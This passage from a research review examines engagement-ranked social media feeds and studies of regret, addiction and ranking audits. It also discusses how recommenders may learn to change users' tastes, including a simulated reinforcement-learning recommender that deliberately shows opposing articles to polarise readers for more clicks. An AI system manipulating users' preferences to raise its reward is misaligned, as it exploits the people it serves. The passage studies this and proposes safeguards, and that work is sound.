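If a platform removed everything that users felt they ought not to enjoy, it could remove harmless fun along with the clips they regret. Someone who watches silly videos after a hard day may be getting exactly what she needs, even if she would be embarrassed to say so in a survey. How strong this objection is depends on what the survey asks. People asked what kind of content they like may describe the person they would like to be. They are less likely to do that when asked whether they are glad they spent the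 last half hour as they did, although guilt can still affect their answer.

### Whether regret drives users away

The two-selves model partly supports the defence that a company loses the users it makes miserable. But the threat of users leaving only stops the company from making the feed worse than the alternative. The company has no reason to offer a user 9 units of benefit if she would still come back for 1. Even this limited protection works only if she correctly judges how much she benefits from her visits.

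There is some evidence that companies lose users through regret. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied "tolerance", their term for when people continue with something after realising that it doesn't interest them. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, tolerance was a recurring source of frustration and wasted time. In records from shopping and short-video platforms, people who showed more signs of tolerance were less active. This could be because people who are already losing interest in an app show more signs of tolerance and also use the app less.

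An experiment on a video platform with millions of users provides better evidence. When Zou and colleagues trained the recommender to distinguish signs of tolerance from signs of interest, the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. The company therefore had a commercial reason to reduce unwanted viewing, but it had been missing this gain because its system counted that viewing as success.

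*Addictive Platforms* describes a model in which competition can weaken this discipline, even though a better rival gives users a better alternative. Platforms in the model can make a service more addictive at the expense of its quality, which lowers the benefit of joining but makes each further minute more attractive to those who have joined. When attention is scarce, more competition leads platforms to make their services more addictive so they can take time from one another, and quality falls. Users may then be better off if their time on the platforms is limited.

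## What experiments show about feeds and satisfaction

The two-selves model explains how a feed could keep people using it for longer without benefiting them more. To find out whether real feeds do this, researchers have to compare how people use a feed with what they say about it. Some experiments test the ranking itself. Others limit or remove a whole app, so their results also reflect everything else the app offers, including contact with friends.

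### Twitter's choices, rated by its users

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested the engagement-based ranking on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Many took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers.

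Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown when they used Twitter. A "yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1. Tweets from both feeds averaged just over 0.5, so people were fairly content with either. The average was slightly higher for the engagement ranking, equivalent to about one tweet in forty moving from "indifferent" to "yes". Among political tweets, its average was lower, equivalent to about one in fifteen moving one step down the scale.

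The table gives these and other results in standard deviations, which measure how much users' average answers to a question differ from one another.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see similar tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see similar tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
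| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

The ranking made readers feel more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. When they read political tweets, only anger rose significantly. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention and contented people seem more likely to return.

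The researchers conclude that the ranking underperforms at giving users what they say they want. The evidence supports this for political tweets, but users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices for the feed as a whole, so the audit does not show that ranking made Twitter worse for them. The benefit was still surprisingly small. Twitter's ranking could draw on the whole platform and on each user's history, and the company's own experiments had found that it increased the time people spent there, yet users rated its choices barely better than the most recent posts from the people they followed.

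The ratings are an imperfect measure of satisfaction. People judged each tweet in a survey instead of scrolling past the dull ones, and some of their answers may have reflected the preferences they wished they had. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

A newer audit looked at broader values instead of single tweets. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed, and the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

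They compared the results using rank correlations, which run from 1 when two orderings match to −1 when one reverses the other. Participants' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and the algorithm then tended to pick posts that fitted those values less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

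Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. In Twitter's published code, a reply could count 27 times as much as a like. If a conservationist wrote an indignant reply to a post mocking national parks, the ranker would record the reply as engagement and show her more posts like it. This explanation is plausible but untested. It is based on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 7% of engagement events were replies.

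A mismatch of values also does not necessarily mean dissatisfaction, since a conservationist may enjoy football highlights. Participants thought the algorithm promoted values slightly in line with their own, so either they had not noticed the mismatch or it did not bother them much.

### Feeds that users arrange

A platform could rank posts by what people say they want instead of by engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had already rated and keeping the ten with the highest ratings, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, and it left readers happier.

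But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because people had rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents were about as common as before. A platform that ranked this way might therefore give people a calmer feed with more of what they already believed.

The problem may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. About half were in it because Twitter had predicted engagement with them, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The result suggests that a platform could avoid the drawback by adding a similar rule.

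*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* studied the question on a much smaller scale, interviewing 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In a preliminary survey, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news, such as a conspiracy theory or a post from an unreliable outlet, but gave that category at most one coin.

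Of the 38 people who met the other requirements, 34 showed a gap. This is a poor estimate of how common such gaps are, because the instructions told people to react instinctively and a single reaction could be enough to count as a gap. The researchers wanted to learn how people explained their gaps, not how common gaps were, so they left out the four people without one. One participant had once liked a conspiracy theory post and then received many similar ones.

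In the interviews, each participant chose one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, a politically undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The participant then designed a news feed for that person from 15 posts, ranking some and discarding others. The researchers asked them to design for someone else so that they would say what a feed ought to contain without having to defend their own habits.

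Participants put posts from trustworthy sources near the top and tried to include a variety of views and enough personally relevant material to keep the imaginary user interested. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by the engagement each had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants called their own versions more satisfying and described the engagement ranking as divisive and oversimplified.

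Unsurprisingly, people preferred a feed they had just spent part of an hour designing. The alternative was also crude, since it ranked posts by general popularity and wasn't tailored to the imaginary user. Nobody used either feed for a week afterwards, so the study cannot show whether the more worthy one would have been duller. People may well choose differently when planning someone else's reading than when choosing their own after coming home tired.

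The participants' feeds had about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, which seems to conflict with the drawback that Milli and colleagues found. However, the researchers had deliberately included a range of views in the 15 posts, and the interviews encouraged participants to think about what was good for a reader. People rating tweets for themselves had no such prompt. Asking people what they want may therefore have different political effects depending on whether the question leads them to think as an individual or as an editor.

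### Users who steer the feed

Hardly anyone on a real platform can design their feed directly, but many people try to influence it through what they click. A listener might skip a song she likes because she does not want a week of similar songs. The service would record the skip as a sign of dislike.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested how far people do this, using a music player built for the study. The researchers told some of the 750 participants that the system learned mainly from likes and dislikes, told others that it learned from how long people listened, and gave the rest no information. Separately, they told half the participants that their behaviour would shape their own recommendations, and the other half that it would go into general data about listeners' preferences. Apart from small differences in wording, everyone saw the same player and songs.

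Both pieces of information changed what people did. For example, participants who expected personal recommendations used the like and dislike buttons more. They might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but Cen, one of the researchers, argues against this in *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, because some of the behaviour that changed had not been mentioned in the instructions. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they definitely behaved strategically on the platforms they normally use.

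This gives some support to Shirali's model, in which users can train an engagement-driven system by refusing what tempts them. It also complicates the idea that behaviour shows impulse and surveys show reflection, because people give some likes deliberately to steer the algorithm. A system that treated those likes as spontaneous reactions could misjudge what its most careful users want. The experiment showed only that people try to steer, not whether they ended up with music they liked better. Pressing a button in a short study also takes less self-control than refusing tempting videos every night.

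### Switching the ranking off

The largest tests of how ranking affects use took place during the 2020 American election, before short videos dominated Facebook and Instagram. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give consenting users of both apps a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Those users were less active, and their average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

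People given chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, Fortune (2023) reported, so they did not necessarily spend less time on screens overall. This suggests that the ranked feeds held people's attention better than the chronological ones. The experiments' main findings concern use and political attitudes, not satisfaction, so they do not show whether people enjoyed the ranked feeds more.

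Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report a later experiment in which they did ask users about well-being. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

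Moving people from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Of those who moved, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one reduced engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither change had a significant effect on people's well-being.

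The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in other ways. About one person in seven also admitted to not following the assignment most of the time, which would make any effect look smaller. General well-being is also an imprecise measure of a feed's effects, because someone could find X noticeably more tiresome after the change without becoming less satisfied with her life. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that engagement ranking on X makes the average user much happier or much unhappier within two months.

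### Use that people would rather avoid

Users who dislike how long they spend on an app may not blame the ranking or care whether it is responsible. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured this problem for social media as a whole. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

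The economists call use addictive when it involves both habit formation and a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that she plans to use it less but then doesn't. They tested for each separately.

To test for habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than comparable participants. If they had been responding only to the money, their use should have returned to normal once the payments stopped.

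To test for self-control problems, the researchers let one group of participants set daily time limits on each app. A limit took effect the next day, and users usually could not override it immediately. In this group, 89% set limits, which someone who always used their phone exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to do. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and its members were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

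Allcott and colleagues then used both results in a mathematical model of how people choose. They estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the reduction the limits produced, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as the participants' behaviour. They add in the original 2022 paper that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

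Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When the researchers asked people how much they would ideally have used their phones, about 42% wanted no change and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

People felt slightly better after cutting down, though one might expect a much larger improvement if a third of use is unwanted. The table below compares this experiment with two in which people gave up a platform entirely, and with the change of feed on X.

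| What changed | Effect on well-being, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Payment to use social media less (Allcott and colleagues) | +0.09 |
| Self-chosen time limits (Allcott and colleagues) | +0.04, not significant |
| Four weeks without Facebook (Allcott and colleagues) | +0.09 |
| Five further weeks without Facebook or Instagram (Allcott and colleagues) | about +0.05 |
| Algorithmic feed on X switched on or off (Gauthier and colleagues) | no significant effect |

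Only the experiment in the last row isolates the effect of ranking. In the others, people also lost some or all of their contact with friends, their news and their exposure to advertisements, so no part of the improvement can be attributed to the feed in particular. Allcott and colleagues calculate that an improvement of 0.09 is between a quarter and two fifths of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help or group training. In the 2020 experiment, the gain came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

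People can also benefit greatly overall from a platform even when some of their use is unwanted. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for the United States. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

The experiment may understate the problem today, because it took place before short-video feeds spread across most platforms. Its sample was also unrepresentative, and the estimated effect of self-control problems rises when the researchers weight the sample to match the American population. On the other hand, the researchers guided participants through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. Offering the feature only in a settings menu would probably have less effect.

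### Using an app one would prefer not to exist

The dollar values of platforms come from asking people how much they would have to be paid to give one up while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, argue that the answers can be misleading. A student may dislike Instagram but find it worse to be the only one of her friends not using it. She would want a lot of money to quit by herself, but would be glad if Instagram disappeared for everyone.

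The researchers tested this by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and make the offer to students whose answers implied that they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated could lose a deal she wanted.

| Average answer among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
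|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other students are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students to leave | $24 | $6 |

These students benefit from both apps by the usual measure, in the first row, but the measure in the last row shows that the average user would be better off if nobody on campus had them. In the original paper, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) find that the platforms' total effect on welfare changes from positive to negative when the calculation includes harm to non-users. Non-users were willing to pay even more than users to have the apps gone.

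Students disagreed more than the averages suggest. Fewer than half of Instagram users (46%) attached a negative value to its presence on campus, so the average was negative because some of them felt strongly. Answers to a direct question also differed somewhat from the prices. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60% would have paid to remove it from campus for a month. Some of them may have wanted a break, perhaps during term, without wanting the app to disappear. Only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included as an app with no social side, so the students were not simply hostile to technology.

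Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they kept using it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Fewer gave reasons such as entertainment or addiction.

These answers weaken the argument that return visits show a feed is worth people's time. A student who checks Instagram to avoid being left out is making a considered choice, and it may be the right one, but the visit is worthwhile to her partly because other people's use has made staying off the app worse. A company could therefore have excellent retention among users who aren't acting on impulse but also aren't glad the app exists.

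The experiment provides much less evidence about ranking, because it removed the whole app. A student who fears missing her friends' news would still have to look for it in a chronological feed. The participants were also all students, who may depend more than older adults on the platforms their classmates use.

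## How a feed could change tastes instead of serving them

Experiments on ranking compare what a feed gives people with what they want at the time, but the feed may also change what they want. This could happen through exposure alone, through a feedback loop between the system's guesses and the user's habits, or because changing users' tastes raises the metric the system is built to maximise.

A feed can change tastes through exposure alone, even if nobody designed it to. People often come to like what they encounter repeatedly, as listeners do in Knight's model of familiarity. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often comes before a preference and creates it. A man who watches chess videos because they happen to appear may become a chess fan. A feed that picked clips at random could have this effect, and so could a radio station or a friend's record collection.

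A feedback loop requires a system that learns. Suppose a viewer would accept 52% of cooking clips and 50% of travel clips, and a recommender that has detected the difference shows her only cooking. If each week of cooking clips raises her acceptance of them by two percentage points, she will accept 72% after ten weeks, while travel stays at 50%. Her slight preference has become a strong one, and someone checking the records could conclude that the recommender had been right about her tastes from the start.

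*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a loop of this kind mathematically. The recommender in the model learns by trial and error and assumes that tastes are fixed, but users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it still learns what people like. But a recommender that explores less and relies more on its current best guesses can polarise users' tastes. The paper also describes an earlier model of news recommendation in which reducing randomness made the recommender more effective and readers' opinions more extreme.

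Both of these processes can happen even when a system ignores future engagement. Long-horizon optimisation, which selects items for their effect on total engagement over many future sessions, can also favour items that change the user's tastes in ways that increase later engagement.

### When changing the user pays

Imagine a feed that offers one item per session to a user with varied tastes, who accepts 60% of what it offers. The feed could instead spend three sessions showing her items she accepts only 40% of the time. Suppose this narrowed her tastes, so that she accepted 90% from then on.

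| Sessions counted | Expected acceptances if the feed serves her present tastes | Expected acceptances if the feed changes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

A system that optimises one session at a time never makes the change, because 40% is always worse than 60%. Over five sessions the two policies tie, and over ten the change does clearly better. Engineers often express the horizon as a discount factor, which makes each session count for a fixed fraction of the one before. If the sessions continue indefinitely, changing this user's tastes is the better policy whenever the discount factor is above about 0.74.

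Training makes the feed more likely to show sequences of items with high total engagement. This can change people's tastes even if nobody intends it and the system has no concept of taste.

The arithmetic is the same whether the change is good or bad. The three poor sessions could be an introduction to opera, and the user who accepts 90% could be delighted to have discovered it. They could also have turned her into someone who clicks on any insult to the other political party. An objective that counts only acceptances scores both outcomes equally.

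### Russell's argument about predictable users

In 2017, *Unknowable Manipulators* described engagement as a reinforcement learning problem in which the user's mental state is part of the environment that the system acts on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the idea better known in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Russell argues that the way to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not simply to show people what they like.

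Suppose an undecided reader clicks on half of all left-wing articles and half of all right-wing ones, while a partisan clicks on 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Both would click on half the articles in a balanced selection. But once the feed has learned their habits, it can get a click rate of 90% from the partisan and never more than 50% from the undecided reader. The feed could therefore get more clicks by turning undecided readers into partisans.

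A platform benefits when users strongly like something its feed can supply. Predictability alone is not enough, since a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but of no use to the platform. Predictability matters more directly if the company scores its system on the accuracy of its forecasts. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how a platform can make its forecasts look better by pushing users' behaviour towards them. For example, if it forecasts a 30% chance that a user will open a notification and the true chance is 20%, more insistent notifications could raise the true chance to 30%.

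In remarks quoted by the New Statesman, Russell also described this as something that has already happened, saying that social media algorithms learned to modify the user's mind to increase their own reward. The argument does not fully support that claim. If a ranker is trained only to predict whether someone will click on the next item, her clicks next month do not count in its training, so training would never favour the three poor sessions. The ranker would be rewarded for changing her tastes only if its objective covered a longer period or if some other process rewarded long-run results.

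### How an incentive reaches the system

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes how to check whether an objective could create an incentive to influence something. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. A system can have an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to the quantity it maximises. A feed that maximises clicks could have this incentive on a user's opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. It could not have this incentive on the opinions she held before she opened the app, because nothing it shows her now can alter them.

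The diagram also suggests a remedy. Engineers could reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, rather than for her actual clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing her tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) object in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that if she became interested in politics for reasons of her own, the model would be out of date and the feed would keep showing her very little politics.

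Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is. An incentive may also have no effect if training never lets the system benefit from it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how such incentives can start to affect a system's behaviour.

In one test, an algorithm repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. The researchers set the algorithm to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did. They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy's own objective still covered only the current round, but large groups of copies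 often learned to cooperate because the selection between copies rewarded long-run results.

Krueger and colleagues made the same comparison with a simple simulated news recommender. Each article it featured increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the featured articles visited less often. Selection between copies made the recommender more accurate, but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of selection, not about how easily real readers' interests change.

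Companies also select between rankers. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), for example, reports a seven-day test of a new system for finding candidate videos on the Brazilian version of Kwai, a short-video app. Usage time rose by 0.37%, and the number of users who came back on the seventh day rose by 0.19%. If a company keeps whichever versions improve retention, it could end up favouring ones that change users, even if every version predicts only immediate reactions. This selection is weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because a company compares far fewer versions and many other things affect the result.

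### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender influences users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They test for this by imagining the system trained again in a world where recommendations don't affect tastes. If it would make different recommendations there, it exploits user tampering. The feed in the ten-session example meets this definition, because it would not show items with a 40% acceptance rate if they didn't change the user's tastes.

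Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated readers who each received 30 political articles, one at a time. Each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other kinds. Whenever the system showed readers an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side. The researchers based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

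The recommender learned by reinforcement learning and had no information about opinions, only counts of the articles it had shown from each source and the clicks they had received. With left-wing readers, it settled on a strategy with three stages:

- In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of reader it was dealing with.
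- In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these readers seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan.
- In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start.

The system did the reverse with right-wing readers. Centrists could not be polarised in the simulation, and the system served their existing tastes. It also used the strategy on kinds of reader that were absent from its training.

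A much simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned similar totals. Tampering therefore gained the system little here, which suggests that a company could avoid it without losing much. But training kept producing the tampering strategy even though its advantage was small. The experiment is weaker evidence about real feeds, which have far more than three kinds of content and whose readers also change for reasons unrelated to the feed.

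### Forecasting changes in taste before release

Carroll, Russell and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. This is difficult because a platform records which items users saw and chose, but not what they liked.

The method trains a neural network on those records. The network estimates a user's current tastes from her history. A fixed rule then uses the estimate to predict which item she will choose from the next list, assuming she usually picks something close to her tastes, with some randomness. Training compares the prediction with her actual choice and adjusts the network. To predict well over a long history, the network has to capture how tastes respond to what people see.

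The company can then test a new recommender on simulated versions of its users. The recommender produces a list, the network predicts a choice, the choice becomes part of the history, and the process repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how tastes would change.

A forecast of how tastes will change doesn't show which changes are bad. Without trying to define these, Carroll and colleagues choose a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as a warning. In one safe shift, users keep their initial tastes. In another, which the researchers call natural, tastes develop as they would under random recommendations.

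The method measures a departure by comparing how much a user values the items she chose under the new recommender with how much she would have valued them if her tastes had followed the safe shift. If she values an evening's viewing at 8 with the tastes she has acquired from the feed, but would have valued it at 1 with her original tastes, the departure is 7.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because they needed to know the users' true tastes. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most began near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 degrees, and much less randomly near 270, so users near 270 were the easiest to satisfy.

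With random recommendations, tastes drifted towards 80 degrees. A short-horizon recommender pushed some of them towards 270 degrees instead, and a long-horizon one did this much more strongly. The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, judged by their current tastes and by the two safe alternatives. The penalised recommenders were trained to weight all three values equally, while the others were trained to maximise only the value under current tastes.

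| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows what a platform would count as engagement, and the ordinary long-horizon recommender scored highest of the four. It achieved 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, with content that its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented this but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it might matter more to a company that depends on advertising.

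These results used the simulated users' true tastes, which no company could observe. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the penalised long-horizon recommender still scored better overall than the unpenalised one. But the network underestimated the harm from the unpenalised system. Judged by users' initial tastes, the content chosen under that system had an estimated value of 1.28 but a true value of −0.08.

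Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change tastes, so the simulation shows that their method can detect and reduce such changes, but not how often they happen. Random recommendations are also a strange standard for natural changes in taste, since friends, schools and shops all select what people encounter. A penalty for departing from safe shifts could make a feed less likely to introduce someone to opera, and the researchers accept that their approach will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

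The short-horizon recommender also changed people's tastes, which fits Lankireddy and colleagues' analysis of feedback loops. Optimising a system only for immediate reactions removes the reward for changing people's tastes, but their tastes may still change.

### Whether deployed systems could learn to do this

One objection is that many rankers predict only immediate reactions. X's published ranking model, for example, predicts fifteen reactions, and coming back the next day is not one of them. However, other companies now train their systems on longer-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift in the industry from short-term signals towards long-term engagement and retention. The researchers built such a system for the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which uses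 it in its home feed, search, related images and notifications.

Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that predicts return visits rather than training the system on the visits directly, because these are infrequent, happen later, and are hard to credit to any particular recommendation. Among people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week for two weeks, about 4% used it on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring chains of related ones tended to come before this increase, while skimming large numbers of images did not. The ranker now predicts some of the behaviours that preceded heavier use and includes them in its weighted score. In one test, this raised the number of weekly active users by 0.1%.

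Pinterest also tested a reward for getting people interested in something new. Wang and colleagues reasoned that long-term retention depends partly on people finding new uses for the platform. When a user engaged with an image unlike any of her established interests, they doubled the weight of that example in training. The proportion of weekly users who used Pinterest for at least two purposes rose by 0.18%. The company was training its ranker to change users' habits by widening their interests, which is the opposite of what Russell fears. It is unclear from the figures whether people acquired new tastes or the system found ones they already had.

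The horizons in these systems vary a good deal. Pinterest's labels cover what a user does later the same day. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise the value of a whole session on a video platform. In a test on 40 million users, it increased the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a system that optimised one step at a time. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranker that Pinterest trained to predict whether people would return within a week to images they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on saved images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

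*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes the system with the longest horizon, which optimises the lasting relationship between a viewer and a creator. On Kwai's live streams, it increased revenue by 38.64%. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, it raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The revenue figure suggests that training for long relationships can change what viewers do on a large scale, at least where they can spend money on performers. But the increase could have come from better matches, stronger attachments, or both.

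Another objection is that human tastes may be hard to change. All the simulations assume that recommendations change people, and the researchers chose how easily. If three poor sessions raised the acceptance rate in the earlier example from 60% to only 65%, the feed would not recover the lost acceptances until the fifteenth session. Someone who opens an app five times a day would reach that point in three days, so even a small change could increase total acceptances if it lasted. The gain would be much smaller if her tastes returned to normal after a week without further influence.

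The signal for learning to change tastes is also weak. A 0.021% rise in retention means roughly two more returning users in every ten thousand, and Kuaishou's test gave the new system to a fifth of its users. To learn a strategy like the one in the example, a system would have to connect a small gain with particular items it showed several sessions earlier. This is much harder than learning which clip someone will finish, and probably explains why Pinterest relies on same-day behaviour.

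A large platform can partly make up for a weak signal by observing many people. Suppose a system randomly shows a less promising kind of item in one session out of ten. Only one user in a thousand would see it in three particular sessions in a row, but on a platform with 100 million users that is 100,000 people. The system could find a pattern in their later behaviour that it couldn't find in any one person's history.

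## Whether real feeds change tastes, and when that harms autonomy

Suppose a man watched two cooking clips a week in January and twenty a week in June. His taste may have changed, or the recommender may only have learned about an interest he already had. The company may also have acquired thousands of cooking clips in March and shown them to everyone. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that these explanations are hard to tell apart when a system keeps learning from the people it influences.

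An experiment can separate changes in people's tastes from changes in what their feeds offer. Researchers would randomly assign similar people to two different feeds for a while, then give both groups the same feed, one that ignores everything they did in the meantime. Suppose the first group's feed was full of cooking, and its members chose cooking 30% of the time, compared with 10% in the second group. If both groups choose cooking 10% of the time from the shared feed, the whole difference came from what the original feeds offered. If they choose it 18% and 10% of the time, eight of the twenty points remain even though both groups now have the same options. The system's learning can't explain those eight points, because the shared feed doesn't use it.

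Even a lasting difference could mean that people discovered a taste they already had. In the theory of *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, a consumer who is only learning her own fixed preferences can give shifting and inconsistent evaluations, much as if she were making up her preferences as she went.

Many experiments carry out only the first half of this design. To check their model of Netflix viewing, Zielnicki and colleagues divided users into eight groups of about a million. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from other categories. Differences between the groups show how strongly the titles people are shown affect what they watch. To detect a change in taste, Netflix would also have to stop showing the extra titles and see whether people still picked more unscripted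 shows from an ordinary homepage.

Waiting until an intervention ends is not enough to show that users have changed if the recommender has been learning from it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with a moderation campaign meant to promote a social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and engagement stayed higher after it ended. The paper attributes this mainly to the recommender, which learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. A company could easily have mistaken the result for a lasting change in its users.

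### The Spotify podcast experiment

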